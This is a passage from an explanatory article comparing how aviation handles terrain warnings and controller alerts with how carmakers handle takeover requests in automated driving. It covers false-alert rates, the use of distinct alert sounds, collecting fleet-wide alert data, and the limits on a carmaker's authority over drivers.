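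Volpe assumed that a traditional terrain warning gives pilots 12 to 15 seconds, which is not much longer than the ten seconds a car normally waits under UNECE's Regulation 157 before starting its stopping manoeuvre. But pilots are already monitoring the flight and have a rehearsed response, while the driver may have to put down a tablet and work out what is wrong.

Drivers, pilots and controllers differ most in how often they hear alerts. In the earlier illustration, a driver who uses automation for an hour a day gets about 73 false takeover requests a year, whereas a pilot may never hear a terrain alert. Controllers hear needless alerts far more often than these drivers would, but they have the traffic in view. The pilots' low exposure is therefore the better goal for carmakers. If false requests were rare enough, most drivers would have few chances to learn to doubt takeover requests, even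 if most requests for unplanned events were false.

### Practices that carmakers could borrow

Carmakers could adopt several aviation practices without training drivers at all:

- ranking every warning in the car on a single scale of urgency and playing only one sound at a time
- keeping a unique sound for emergency takeover requests. Diack and colleagues warn that false alerts could lead controllers to disregard other alerts that share the same sound
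- naming the problem in the request, as the FAA requires cockpit alerts to do
- showing the driver clearly when a warning is switched off or unavailable

Carmakers could collect data on alerts from all their cars. Honeywell did this for its terrain system, and one of its engineers analysed records from more than 18 million flights, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Carmakers could use similar records of takeover requests to find which road, sensor or software version was producing false requests. Cars could also download new maps automatically, instead of depending on owners to update them.

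Other practices depend on trained professionals. For example, the FAA lets pilots block an alert in advance if they know a planned manoeuvre will set it off, such as landing with an unusual flap setting. This is safe only if the person understands exactly what the alert protects against and remembers that it is off. A driver who could block takeover requests before familiar roadworks might not notice that the lanes had moved since the day before.

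An airline can also require its pilots to obey a terrain warning and retrain those who don't. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that airlines have procedures to keep the warning system on at all times. A carmaker has no such authority over its customers, who can stop using the automation if they find its takeover requests too annoying.
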